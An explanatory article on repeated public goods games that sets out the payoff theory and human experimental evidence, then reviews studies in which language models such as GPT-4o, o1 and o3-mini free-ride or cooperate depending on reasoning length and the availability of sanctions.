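# Why language-model agents free-ride in repeated public goods games

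## The public goods game: payoffs, repetition and how people play it

A public goods game is an experiment on how people fund something a whole group shares. Each player receives some tokens, the endowment, and privately decides how many to contribute to a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping their own tokens and collecting a share of everyone else's. Free-riding means contributing little or nothing while sharing in what others contribute. Paying taxes and cutting carbon emissions pose a similar problem outside the laboratory. Economists have run the game since the 1970s to learn how much people free-ride and why.

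More recently, researchers have had language models play the game. Some models, including some that reason at length before answering, free-ride almost completely, while others keep contributing round after round. Whether either behaviour is a mistake depends on what the game rewards, which depends on assumptions that are easy to miss.

### Payoffs in a single round

In the usual, linear version of the game a player's earnings in one round are:

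payoff = endowment − own contribution + m × total contributions

The total is the sum of everyone's contributions, including the player's own. The marginal return, m, is what a contributor gets back from each token they contribute. It equals the multiplier divided by the group size, so a multiplier of 1.6 in a group of four gives m = 0.4.

A player who moves one token from their own pile to the pot gives up 1 and gets back m, so they lose 1 − m as long as m is below 1. The loss is the same whatever the others contribute, because their contributions enter the formula as a separate sum. A player who cares only about their own payoff therefore does best by contributing nothing, whatever the rest of the group does. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy. Because every player has the same dominant strategy, universal free-riding is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning the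 only set of choices from which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone.

Each contributed token pays m to each of the n players, or n × m in total. If n × m is greater than 1, every contributed token raises collective welfare, the sum of all payoffs, and the group does best when everybody contributes the whole endowment. The dilemma exists only when m is between 1/n and 1. If m is above 1, contributing also benefits the contributor, and if m is below 1/n, contributing lowers collective welfare.

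In a widely used version of the game, from Fischbacher and Gächter's *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (2009), four players each start with 20 tokens, and m = 0.4. If each player contributes either everything or nothing, five outcomes are possible.

| Players who contribute all 20 | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
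| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

A contributor who switches to keeping the tokens gains 12 in every case, earning 44 instead of 32, 36 instead of 24, and so on down to 20 instead of 8. The other three players lose 8 each, so the group as a whole loses 12. If all four keep their tokens, they end with 20 each, when they could have had 32 each by contributing.

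### What repetition changes

Most experiments run the round several times, often ten. Players get a new endowment each round and see the results before the next one begins. A contribution can therefore affect what others do later, which the single-round argument leaves out.

If everyone knows which round is the last, game theorists can still derive zero contributions by backward induction, reasoning from the last round to the first. In a ten-round game, every self-interested player keeps everything in round ten because no rounds follow. Players who foresee this know in round nine that their choices won't change round ten, so they keep everything in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, draws the standard conclusion that the finite game has a unique equilibrium, with zero contributions in every round.

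The argument requires each player to care only about their own payoff, to believe the same of the others, and to believe that the others believe it too. These beliefs matter because contributing zero is not a dominant strategy in the repeated game as a whole. Take a ten-round game with the numbers above, and suppose a player's three groupmates contribute everything until somebody holds back and nothing from then on. Free-riding from the start earns 44 tokens in the first round and 20 in each of the other nine, 224 in total. Contributing for nine rounds and holding back in the tenth earns 9 × 32 + 44 = 332. A purely selfish player who expects such groupmates should therefore contribute in every round but the last.

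Groupmates don't actually have to be reciprocators for rational players to contribute. Following a 1982 analysis by David Kreps and colleagues, Andreoni describes how rational players may contribute early merely because they suspect that others might reciprocate, or because they want to hide that they themselves will not. In a similar theory by Ambrus and Pathak, selfish players contribute in early rounds to keep reciprocating players contributing, and cut back as the end approaches. Theories of this kind predict that calculating players' contributions will decline over the game rather than stay at zero throughout.

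With an uncertain end, backward induction has no last round to start from. Suppose that after each round there is a chance p, the continuation probability, that another round follows. Suppose also that all n players follow one rule: contribute the whole endowment e as long as everyone always has, and stop for good after any defection, which here means holding back tokens. A player who keeps to the rule earns n × m × e per round. A player who instead keeps the endowment gains (1 − m) × e at once. From the next round on nobody contributes, and the player earns e instead of n × m × e, a loss of (n × m − 1) × e in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is p + p² + p³ + …, which sums to p/(1 − p). Holding back does not pay if the immediate gain is no larger than the expected loss:

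(1 − m) ≤ (n × m − 1) × p/(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the condition for full contribution to be an equilibrium:

p ≥ (1 − m)/((n − 1) × m)

In the example, this minimum p is 0.6/(3 × 0.4) = 0.5. The defector gains 12 tokens now and loses 12 in each later round. At p = 0.5 there is on average one later round, so the gain equals the expected loss. A group of three with the same marginal return needs p of at least 0.75. In a group of five with m = 0.5, the values in Andreoni's experiment, a p of 0.25 would be enough.

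The same threshold applies to how much players value each other's tokens. If a player values each token going to somebody else at a fraction w of a token of their own, contributing is worthwhile even in a single round once w reaches (1 − m)/((n − 1) × m). A one-half chance of another round can therefore sustain, among selfish players, the same contributions that players who value others' tokens at half their own would make in a single round.

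Universal defection is also an equilibrium at every continuation probability. If nobody else will ever contribute, a lone contributor earns 8 instead of 20 without changing what the others do. The condition also supports any common level in between, since contributing 5 tokens each, for example, reduces the gain and the loss in the same proportion. Theory therefore does not predict which of these outcomes a group will reach. Contributing zero is optimal for a selfish player in a single round, but in a repeated game it is optimal only if the player believes that the others will free-ride regardless or that they too have reasoned backward from a known end.

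Experiments disagree on whether an uncertain end changes how people play. *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* reviews earlier work, mainly on the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player relative of the public goods game in which each player chooses only whether to cooperate. In that game, Dal Bó (2005) found more cooperation when the end was random, while Normann and Wallace (2012) found no significant difference. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) surveyed the literature, analysed its pooled data and concluded that random endings generally raise cooperation, and more so as players gain experience.

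### How people play

People typically contribute some of their tokens at first and fewer as the game is repeated. In Andreoni's 1988 experiment, groups of five played ten rounds, and each player received 50 tokens per round. Thirty players, the Partners, stayed in the same group, while 40 Strangers were randomly regrouped after every round. Partners contributed an average of 24.1 tokens in the first round and 5.8 in the tenth. The Strangers' average fell from 25.4 to 12.2. The share of Partners who contributed nothing rose from about 17% to 70%.

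Burton-Chellew and West later found the same pattern in a much larger sample, pooling 237 published games with 17,940 participants in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*. The average first contribution was 49% of the endowment, and contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. Economists have argued about the cause since soon after they discovered the decline.

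One early idea was that players need a few rounds to learn that keeping tokens earns them more. Andreoni tested this by unexpectedly telling some groups after the tenth round that they would play another ten. Players who had learned to free-ride should have continued to do so. Instead, Partners' contributions returned to within 0.2 tokens of their first-round average and stayed close to their earlier pattern for the three rounds before play stopped. Strangers' contributions rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5, but fell to 5.3 two rounds later. Only 15 Partners took part in the restart, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a jump of that size is hard to reconcile with simple learning.

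The experiment is also evidence against the idea that people contribute early as a calculated way to encourage later cooperation. Only Partners could hope to influence people they would meet again, yet Strangers contributed more in all ten rounds.

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, then tried to distinguish players who contribute out of kindness from those who misunderstand the game. The 120 participants again played in groups of five, with new groups every round. Forty played the ordinary game. Another 40 were paid by how their score ranked in the group, with the highest score earning the most. Contributing nothing is still the dominant strategy under rank-based pay, but players can no longer gain jointly by cooperating, so any contributions are probably errors. The last 40 saw their rank but received ordinary pay, which let Andreoni separate the effect of seeing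 one's rank from the effect of being paid for it.

Contributions in the ordinary game fell from 56% of the endowment to 26.5%. When players were paid by rank, contributions fell from 32.7% to 5.4%. Andreoni attributed 43% of all decisions to contribute to kindness and 33% to confusion. The rest could have been either, and he summed up the split as about half and half. Confusion accounted for 81% of decisions to contribute in the first round and 14% in the last. Kindness grew as confusion shrank, and declined only in the second half of the game. Andreoni suggested that people who had come to understand the game tried to cooperate, met too little response and gave up, which he called "frustrated attempts at kindness".

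Fischbacher and Gächter tested that suggestion with 140 students in Zurich. Before or after an ordinary ten-round game, each student filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution of their three groupmates, from 0 to 20 tokens. A random draw decided whose table would count for money. About 55% were conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others contribute more. Another 23% entered zero throughout. The rest either gave more as others' contributions rose but less once others gave a lot, or fitted no type.

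The important detail is how incompletely people match one another. Averaged over all participants, the tables give this line:

own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' average contribution

A player who expects 8 tokens from the others, which is where these groups began, contributes about 4.4 by this rule. If everyone does the same and then expects 4.4, the next contribution is about 2.8, and contributions eventually settle near 1.7, so they can fall a long way even in a group with no free-riders. The real decline was slower, about 0.64 tokens a round, partly because players only partly adjusted their expectations to what they had just seen. To test this mechanism, Fischbacher and Gächter ran simulations. Contributions stayed level when simulated players matched their expectations exactly, but fell much as they had in the laboratory when players followed the schedules people had filled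 in. Giving every player the average schedule made little difference until the last rounds.

### The dispute over confusion

Maxwell Burton-Chellew, a biologist, and his co-authors have pressed a different explanation. They hold that most players are self-interested and mistaken about the payoffs, and that they contribute less as their earnings teach them better. This revives the learning idea in a more specific form, since the size of the group and the marginal return should affect how clearly a player can see the cost of contributing. Burton-Chellew and West measured that by the share of a player's possible payoff range which lies under the player's own control:

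influence = (1 − m)/((1 − m) + m × (n − 1))

With four players and m = 0.4, each player has an influence of one third. When influence is low, changes in the others' contributions make it hard for a player to see what their own contribution costs them. Across the 237 games, contributions fell faster when influence was higher, which is the case in smaller groups and at lower marginal returns.

They also had people play without knowing it was a game. Participants could put virtual money into a "black box" and saw only what came back. In groups of three with a marginal return of 0.4, inputs fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. Disappointment with other people cannot explain this decline. With groups of twelve, or a marginal return of 0.8, inputs ended at just over half.

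The comparison across games is less decisive than it looks because influence rises and falls with the continuation threshold derived above. Both depend on the ratio of (1 − m) to (n − 1) × m, so games in which the cost of contributing is easy to see are also games in which calculating players find cooperation hard to sustain. Burton-Chellew and West controlled for the chance of meeting the same players again, which removes part of this problem.

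*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) provides a more direct test. It kept the Zurich study's four players, 20 tokens and m = 0.4, but varied what 616 participants in Lausanne saw after each of nine rounds. Contributions fell from 49% to 18% of the endowment among participants who saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only their groupmates' contributions. They fell faster when participants saw their earnings as well as their groupmates' contributions, although anyone who understood the payoff formula could have calculated the earnings. Before the main game, participants also played one round with computers that chose at random and gained nothing from contributions, and 82% still contributed something.

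Other economists dispute how much confusion there is. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, found that people contribute significantly more with human partners than with computers, and took this as evidence of real social preferences. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, report that by Wang and colleagues' measure, no more than 4% of participants misunderstood the game after a compulsory quiz. But they point out that 74% in one of the two studies wrongly answered another question, which asked whether the contribution that earns a player most depends on what the others contribute (it does not). Against the confusion explanation, *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* describes an experiment in which telling players which strategies maximise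 individual and group income had no significant effect on their contributions. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) concludes that simple learning cannot produce the kind of decline usually attributed to conditional cooperators.

It is harder to establish why people contribute as they do than to describe the pattern. Burton-Chellew and two co-authors showed in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016) that people divide into the same behavioural types when their partners are computers. The tables in the Zurich study may therefore reflect a misunderstanding of the payoffs as much as a wish to be fair. Whatever their reasons, players who respond to others but give somewhat less will pull the average down. The confusion experiments add a second cause of decline, which is that players respond to their own earnings. This can lower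 contributions without any reaction to other people.

### Language models as players

A language-model agent is a language model that plays the game through text. Each round, a program sends the model the rules, the round number and usually a history of earlier contributions and payoffs, and prompts it for a contribution. The program reads the model's contribution from the number in its reply. Once every player has answered, the program calculates the payoffs, adds the results to the history and starts the next round. The other players may be copies of the same model, other models, people or simple scripts. The same prompt can produce different contributions, so experimenters usually run each game many times.

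Games played by language models differ from laboratory sessions with people in ways that bear on whether the explanations for human behaviour apply. Usually the model retains nothing between requests except what the program includes in the text, so the experimenter controls how many past rounds it can see, a number called the history length. Playing does not alter the model itself, so any change in contributions over the rounds must come from the changed text or from chance variation between answers. The model also receives no money, so the tokens affect its choices only through its instructions and training. An instruction to maximise its own payoff already settles much of what human experiments set out to discover. The model has also very probably met descriptions of the game in its training data, along with the textbook answer of contributing nothing, whereas few first-time human players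 know the game this well.

Experimenters can ask a model to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives a number. This text can affect the choice as well as explain it, because the model produces each word based on all the text before it, including its own. Developers train some models, called reasoning models, to produce long chains of thought before answering, typically by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early and well-known example.

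In a repeated game, long reasoning could in principle lead a model either to contribute or to contribute nothing. The argument for contributing nothing takes two lines of arithmetic and requires no information about the other players. An argument for contributing depends on a guess about how the others will respond, because the rules do not specify this. The chain of thought often shows which of these calculations a model wrote down, but it does not reliably record everything that determined the answer. Some developers release only a summary of the chain of thought, so researchers have to infer the rest from the contributions.

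## More reasoning steps, fewer contributions: tests of GPT-4o, o1 and their contemporaries

The idea that longer thinking might make players less generous comes from research on people. In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) ran ten studies with economic games and found that people who decided quickly cooperated more than people who took their time. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, asked whether language models show the same pattern when they write out more reasoning. Developers have since replaced the models Li and Shirado tested, but the experiments are a good place to start because they varied the amount of reasoning while keeping the rules the same.

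Their public goods game has four players with 100 points each. A player either contributes all 100 points or keeps them, and the pot is doubled, so m = 0.5. A player always ends with 50 more points by keeping them than by contributing, but each player ends with 200 if everyone contributes and 100 if nobody does.

The prompt contains these rules but no goal. It describes everything else, including "preferable strategies, trust level, and future interaction", as uncertain. Li and Shirado deliberately left the future open so that the models would not treat the round as the last. By the condition derived earlier, a one-third chance of another round is enough to make full contribution an equilibrium among selfish players in this game. If a model keeps its points because doing so is the dominant strategy, its reasoning therefore assumes that only its own points count and that later rounds don't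 matter.

### Adding reasoning steps to GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is not a reasoning model, so Li and Shirado could add reasoning to it through the prompt. They asked GPT-4o to list a fixed number of reasoning steps and then state its choice, and they repeated the prompt until the list had the right number of steps. They ran 100 trials for each condition.

Without added reasoning steps, GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials. With five or six steps, contributions fell by roughly 60%. They did not recover with more steps, and with 15, GPT-4o contributed in 33% of trials. Since most of the fall came with the first five or six steps, which considerations appear in the reasoning may matter more than its length.

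In one five-step trial, GPT-4o divided the decision like this:

1. clarify the objective
2. analyse the consequences of cooperating
3. analyse the consequences of defecting
4. compare the outcomes
5. consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest"

That is the wording in the preprint by Li and Shirado; the published version has "maximizing self-interest". Steps 2 to 4 don't settle the choice. A correct comparison shows that contributing leaves the player 50 points worse off, and also that everyone is better off if all contribute. Which of these facts should decide the choice depends on the goal, and the reasoning includes no goal until it mentions self-interest. Given that goal, the dominance argument favors keeping the points.

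GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, so the example may show what objective it tends to assume when it has to name one. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-4o already had a selfish motive, because writing out the steps may have introduced that motive. Li and Shirado do not report how many of the other lists mention self-interest. Reasoning text can also omit what influenced a model's behavior. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), one model treated a particular counterpart noticeably differently than other models did, but in its chain of thought it did not clearly attribute this to the relevant fact about that counterpart.

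Li and Shirado also tested reflection, which involves no list of steps. They let GPT-4o answer, then showed it its answer with the instruction "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." Contributions fell by 57.7%. This must be a relative fall, because with 100 trials per condition a difference in percentage points would be a whole number. GPT-4o therefore still contributed about 41% of the time.

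The fall after reflection makes it unlikely that the list format alone caused the result, but the instruction is not neutral either. It directs attention to outcomes, and a request to answer again may suggest that the first answer was wrong. Because GPT-4o started at 96%, almost any change of answer had to be towards free-riding. Li and Shirado did not give the same instruction to a model that starts by keeping its points, which would show whether reflection makes models more likely to defect or just more likely to switch.

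### Five pairs of models

Next, they compared models as their developers had released them, pairing a model from each of five families with a reasoning counterpart. Each model played the public goods game 100 times. It also played a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players with 100 points each either keep them or give them to the other player, who receives double. In the dictator game, the model divided 100 points between itself and a partner who started with none and had no say in the split.

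| Model | Public goods: contributed | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Dictator game: average share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 95% | 50% |
| o1 | 20% | 16% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 96% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% | 3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 3% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | 100% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 93% | 96% | 32% |
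| Qwen3-30B | 64% | 100% | 50% |
| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The reasoning version contributed less in every pair, but the size of the difference varied enormously. Some of that variation may be unrelated to reasoning. GPT-4o and o1 are separate models that OpenAI released seven months apart, and the Gemini and DeepSeek pairs also consist of separate models. Li and Shirado assume that the models in a pair share most of their training, which is plausible but leaves room for other differences. The Claude and Qwen pairs isolate the effect of reasoning better because each compares the same model with extended thinking on and off. With thinking on, Qwen3-30B made no contributions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet made only six fewer in a hundred, so writing a long chain of thought is not enough to make a model free-ride.

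DeepSeek-V3 is not a reasoning model, yet it contributed in only 23% of trials, so free-riding does not require a reasoning model. It may still have written out a payoff comparison, since Li and Shirado let the models answer in free text, or it may have produced the textbook answer without one. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently defect in single-shot dilemmas with or without reasoning, which makes DeepSeek-V3's behaviour look less unusual.

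The reasoning models' choices in the dictator game are hard to describe as simply selfish. A player who wanted only points would give nothing, yet o1 gave 42% on average and DeepSeek-R1, which never contributed to the public good, gave 28%. Fairness may explain why they gave in this game but often withheld in the public goods game. The partner in the dictator game starts with nothing, whereas everyone in the public goods game starts with 100 points and a player who keeps them takes nothing from anybody. The other two games also allow only all-or-nothing choices, which may matter because a model inclined to give a quarter of its points has to round down to zero. Li and Shirado also found that o1 contributed somewhat more often when the endowment was larger. Scaling up every payoff does not change the dominance argument, so o1 was not just applying it.

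Contributing was always labelled "Option A", and Li and Shirado acknowledge that models can favour an answer because of its position. They recommend randomising the order. GPT-4o did not pick the first option regardless of content. In two further games, where Option A meant paying to punish someone, it chose that option in 98% of trials in one and 13% in the other. But Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose Option A in more than 90% of trials in all four games that offered two options. The label may partly explain their near-perfect contribution rates. If so, a drop in contributions under reasoning could partly reflect more attention to the content.

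More attention to the payoffs does not always mean less cooperation. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) includes a harmony game, in which cooperating is also the best choice for the individual. The reasoning models Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated every time, while the non-reasoning models did not show the same perfect understanding of the task. Li and Shirado did not include a harmony game as a control, so some of GPT-4o's apparent generosity may resemble the human contributions that Andreoni attributed to confusion.

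Results were less consistent in the punishment games, where a model could give up 6 points to remove 30 from another player. A payoff-maximiser would never do this in a single encounter. When a partner had failed to return the model's own gift, the reasoning version punished less often in all five pairs. For example, o1 punished in 4% of trials and GPT-4o in 13%, while Qwen3-30B punished in 57% with reasoning and 96% without. When the victim was a third player, o1 punished in 59% of trials and GPT-4o in 98%, but DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with extended thinking punished every time, slightly more often than their non-reasoning counterparts.

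### Ten rounds in mixed groups

To test whether free-riding earns more over time, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds in groups of four. They ran every mix, from four GPT-4o agents to four o1 agents, 100 times. Each agent received 100 points every round. It could see how many groupmates had contributed and what everyone had earned in all earlier rounds, but it did not know how many rounds would follow. The agents could not talk to each other, so they could influence each other only through their choices.

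All-GPT-4o groups kept contributing at a very high rate. All-o1 groups contributed about 20% of the time throughout, with some fluctuation. They did not show the decline usually seen in human groups, but they started low and had little room to decline.

After ten rounds, the all-GPT-4o groups had earned 3,932 points on average and the all-o1 groups 740. Li and Shirado give no unit, but these figures cannot be gross earnings, because even a group that contributes nothing keeps 4,000 points over ten rounds. They fit a group's total gain over keeping everything, which is 100 points per contribution and at most 4,000. On that reading, the groups contributed 98% and 18.5% of the time, in line with the reported behaviour. The all-o1 groups would then have gained about a fifth as much as the all-GPT-4o groups but ended with roughly 60% as much in total (4,740 points against 7,932).

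In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds, but groups with more o1 agents earned less. Both results follow from the payoff formula. Everyone in a group receives the same share of the pot, so in any round a free-rider earns 100 points more than a contributor. Each missing contribution also reduces the group's total earnings by 100 points. The table shows expected first-round earnings if GPT-4o contributes 95% of the time and o1 20%, the starting rates that Li and Shirado report.

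| Group | Each GPT-4o earns | Each o1 earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GPT-4o | 195 | – | 780 |
| 3 GPT-4o, 1 o1 | 157.5 | 232.5 | 705 |
| 2 GPT-4o, 2 o1 | 120 | 195 | 630 |
| 1 GPT-4o, 3 o1 | 82.5 | 157.5 | 555 |
| 4 o1 | – | 120 | 480 |

Replacing one GPT-4o agent with o1 raises that seat's earnings by 37.5 points and lowers each other agent's by the same amount. An operator who cared only about their own agent would prefer o1 in every row. If all four operators did so, each agent would earn 120 points instead of 195.

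Over the following rounds the advantage shrank. GPT-4o contributed less and less alongside o1, and its decline was steeper in groups with more o1 agents. It behaved much like a conditional cooperator, although it had not been instructed to match the others. The o1 agents contributed somewhat more when they had GPT-4o groupmates, which Li and Shirado compare to a bandwagon effect, but this increase did not offset GPT-4o's decline. In groups with two of each, the overall contribution rate started at 57.5% and settled below 50%, so the average player ended up earning less than 150 points a round, compared with about 198 in all-GPT-4o groups.

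### A public good with a start-up cost

In the linear game, each lost contribution reduces the group's return by the same amount. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, studies a game in which a group must invest in a project before it produces any return. The experiments compared Qwen2.5-7B, chosen for its reasoning ability, with Llama3-8B, chosen for following instructions and answering more intuitively. Qwen tended to free-ride and its groups stagnated, while Llama's groups reached the profitable stage. Mixed populations were more likely to escape deadlock. Contributions were higher and steadier when agents exchanged specific numerical commitments, but vague slogans helped little.

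The experiment shows that two models of similar size can reach opposite outcomes under the same rules. The paper attributes Qwen's failure to its rationality, but the comparison can't establish that. Alibaba and Meta built the two models from different data and trained them differently, and any of these differences could have produced the result. Neither is a reasoning model in the sense used here, and the experiment didn't include a version of Qwen that differed only in how much it reasoned.

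Free-riding is also less obviously the payoff-maximising choice in a game like this. If a group is close to completing the project, the contribution that completes it can bring the contributor more in later returns than it costs. A selfish player's best choice then depends on what the others are likely to do, so if a group never starts the project, its members may have failed to coordinate rather than reasoned their way to free-riding.

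### The comparison with people

Li and Shirado liken their findings to human behaviour, but the human finding is disputed. Rand and colleagues used nearly the same game, with four players and a doubled pot, but let people contribute any amount. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that those who decided within ten seconds contributed 67% of their money on average, while slower deciders contributed 53%.

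Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated one of the studies in 21 laboratories with 3,596 participants. They randomly assigned people either to decide within ten seconds or to wait at least that long. About 66% of those under time pressure answered too late, while only 7.5% of the others answered too early. Among people who kept to their time limit, the group under time pressure contributed 10.37 percentage points more than the other group. With everyone included, it contributed 0.37 points less. Selection probably explains the difference between these results. Slow deciders tend to contribute less anyway, so excluding them from the group under time pressure raises its average contribution even if the deadline changed nobody's decision.

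Other results are mixed. Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, objected that people could think for as long as they liked on the instruction screen before the ten seconds began. When they put the time limit on the instructions as well, time pressure reduced cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) found more cooperation under time pressure, but noted that none of 12 earlier studies by groups unconnected to Rand's had done so. The largest of these reviews is *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited*, a meta-analysis of 82 experiments with 29,087 participants by Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues. It found a small positive effect of intuition that depended entirely on six experiments that prompted people to rely on emotion.

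The drop in GPT-4o's contributions is far larger than any of these effects and doesn't depend on them. The intervention was also different, because someone who waits ten seconds may spend them thinking about anything, whereas GPT-4o had to write its steps down. Before the clock started, the human participants in the replication had also read that they would personally lose money by contributing and that the interaction would end after one decision, so even the fastest of them had seen the case for free-riding. GPT-4o had to work out that case itself, and may not have done so when it answered without added steps.

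Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback taught models to give spontaneously, and that the greed came with reasoning techniques first developed for zero-sum games such as poker. They tested neither claim. A simpler possibility is that training on problems with one correct answer makes reasoning models more likely to choose the textbook answer, which is to contribute nothing. Neither account easily explains why Claude 3.7 Sonnet still contributed in 93% of trials with extended thinking switched on.

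## Fifteen rounds with a choice between groups with and without sanctions

Li and Shirado's agents could influence their groupmates only by contributing or holding back. People can often also reward and penalise each other, or leave groups they dislike. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents both options. The experiment ran between January and March 2025, and developers have since replaced all the models in it, but it is still useful because the agents had to write down a reason for every decision.

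### An incentive that depends on who joins

Seven agents, all running the same model, play 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joins either the sanctioning group or the sanction-free group. It then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its group's pot, which the program multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally among the group's members. Every agent then receives another 20 tokens, which agents in the sanction-free group keep and those in the sanctioning group can spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward adds 1 to the recipient's payoff, and each token spent on punishment subtracts 3.

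Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes. The marginal return, m, is 1.6 divided by the number of agents in the group, so it changes as agents move between groups.

| Members in the group | m | Effect of contributing all 20 tokens on the contributor's own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | +12 |
| 2 | 0.80 | −4 |
| 4 | 0.40 | −12 |
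| 7 | 0.23 | −15.4 |

A lone member faces no dilemma and earns 52 tokens by contributing everything, as much as each member of a fully cooperating group of seven. In groups of two or more, free-riding earns more than contributing in a single round unless sanctions outweigh the gain, which they easily can. If the other six members of a group of seven each assign one punishment token to a free-rider, it loses 18 tokens, more than it saved by not contributing. But punishing also costs tokens, so a selfish agent would rather leave it to the others.

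The published prompts show an agent which group it is in, but not how many others have joined, so it has to guess m from earlier rounds. It sees its own last five rounds, including the reasons it wrote, and the choices and payoffs of all the other agents. The program shuffles their labels every round, so the agent can't track any of them over time. The prompts state no goal, but they show the agent's accumulated payoff and its rank in past rounds, which may suggest that earnings matter. They don't give the number of rounds, which rules out backward induction.

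### What people did in the same game

The design comes from a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, in which 84 students played 30 rounds in populations of twelve. Their experiment had one different rule, under which a person alone in a group kept the endowment and made no decision, so nobody could profit from being alone.

Gürerk (2007), in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, reports that only 36.9% of participants chose the sanctioning group in the first round. They contributed more than people in the other group (12.7 tokens against 7.3) but earned less (38.1 against 44.4) because they punished free-riders heavily. From the fifth round on, high contributors in the sanctioning group earned more than free-riders in the sanction-free group, and people switched to the sanctioning group. By the last round, 92.9% had joined it, and contributions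 there averaged 19.4 tokens. Contributions usually decline when people cannot punish each other, and in the sanction-free group they had fallen to zero.

Punishment seems to have mattered more than rewards. Participants assigned 1.66 punishment tokens for every reward token. People who had been punished tended to contribute more in the next round, while rewards had no significant effect. In a follow-up, Gürerk offered some participants a group that allowed only rewards. Cooperation there started fairly high but decayed. A group that allowed only punishment did as well as the original group, which allowed both.

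Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the 2006 experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. In five of the laboratories, the results met all their criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford, only 63.9% of participants ended up in the sanctioning group, and in both Oxford and Warsaw, members of the sanctioning group did not earn significantly more than members of the group without sanctions.

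### Four patterns over time

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested nine model configurations. They ran most of them five times but could afford only one run each of o1-preview (an early release of o1) and o3-mini at high effort, the highest of its three reasoning settings. The table gives averages over all rounds for seven of the nine configurations. An agent counts as a free-rider in any round in which it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

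| Model | Tokens contributed (of 20) | Joined the sanctioning group | Free-riders | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.07 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.83 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.49 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.71 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.47 |
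| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 36.95 |

The round-by-round contributions fall into four patterns. In one, the four models without special training in reasoning became more cooperative. One Llama-3.3-70B agent, for example, contributed 10 tokens in the first round, 18 in the third and all 20 by the sixth. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 also increased their contributions, but gave less. DeepSeek-V3 never free-rode here, although it contributed in only 23% of Li and Shirado's one-round trials, so that earlier result doesn't show a fixed disposition to free-ride.

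Only o1-mini's contributions declined steadily; it left the sanctioning group and ended up contributing nothing. Contributions from o3-mini hardly changed at low and medium reasoning effort. One medium-effort agent joined the sanctioning group and contributed 10 tokens in all 15 rounds. In the first round it described 10 as a balance between its own benefit and the group's, and in later rounds it explained that everyone else was contributing the same. o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini, each run only once, swung between high and low contributions.

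On these averages, every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model, which is the basis for the paper's title. Within o3-mini, however, contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. This is the experiment's only comparison of one model at different amounts of reasoning. The high-effort figure comes from one run, so the comparison is weak evidence that more reasoning increases contributions, but it counts against a simple rule that more reasoning reduces them.

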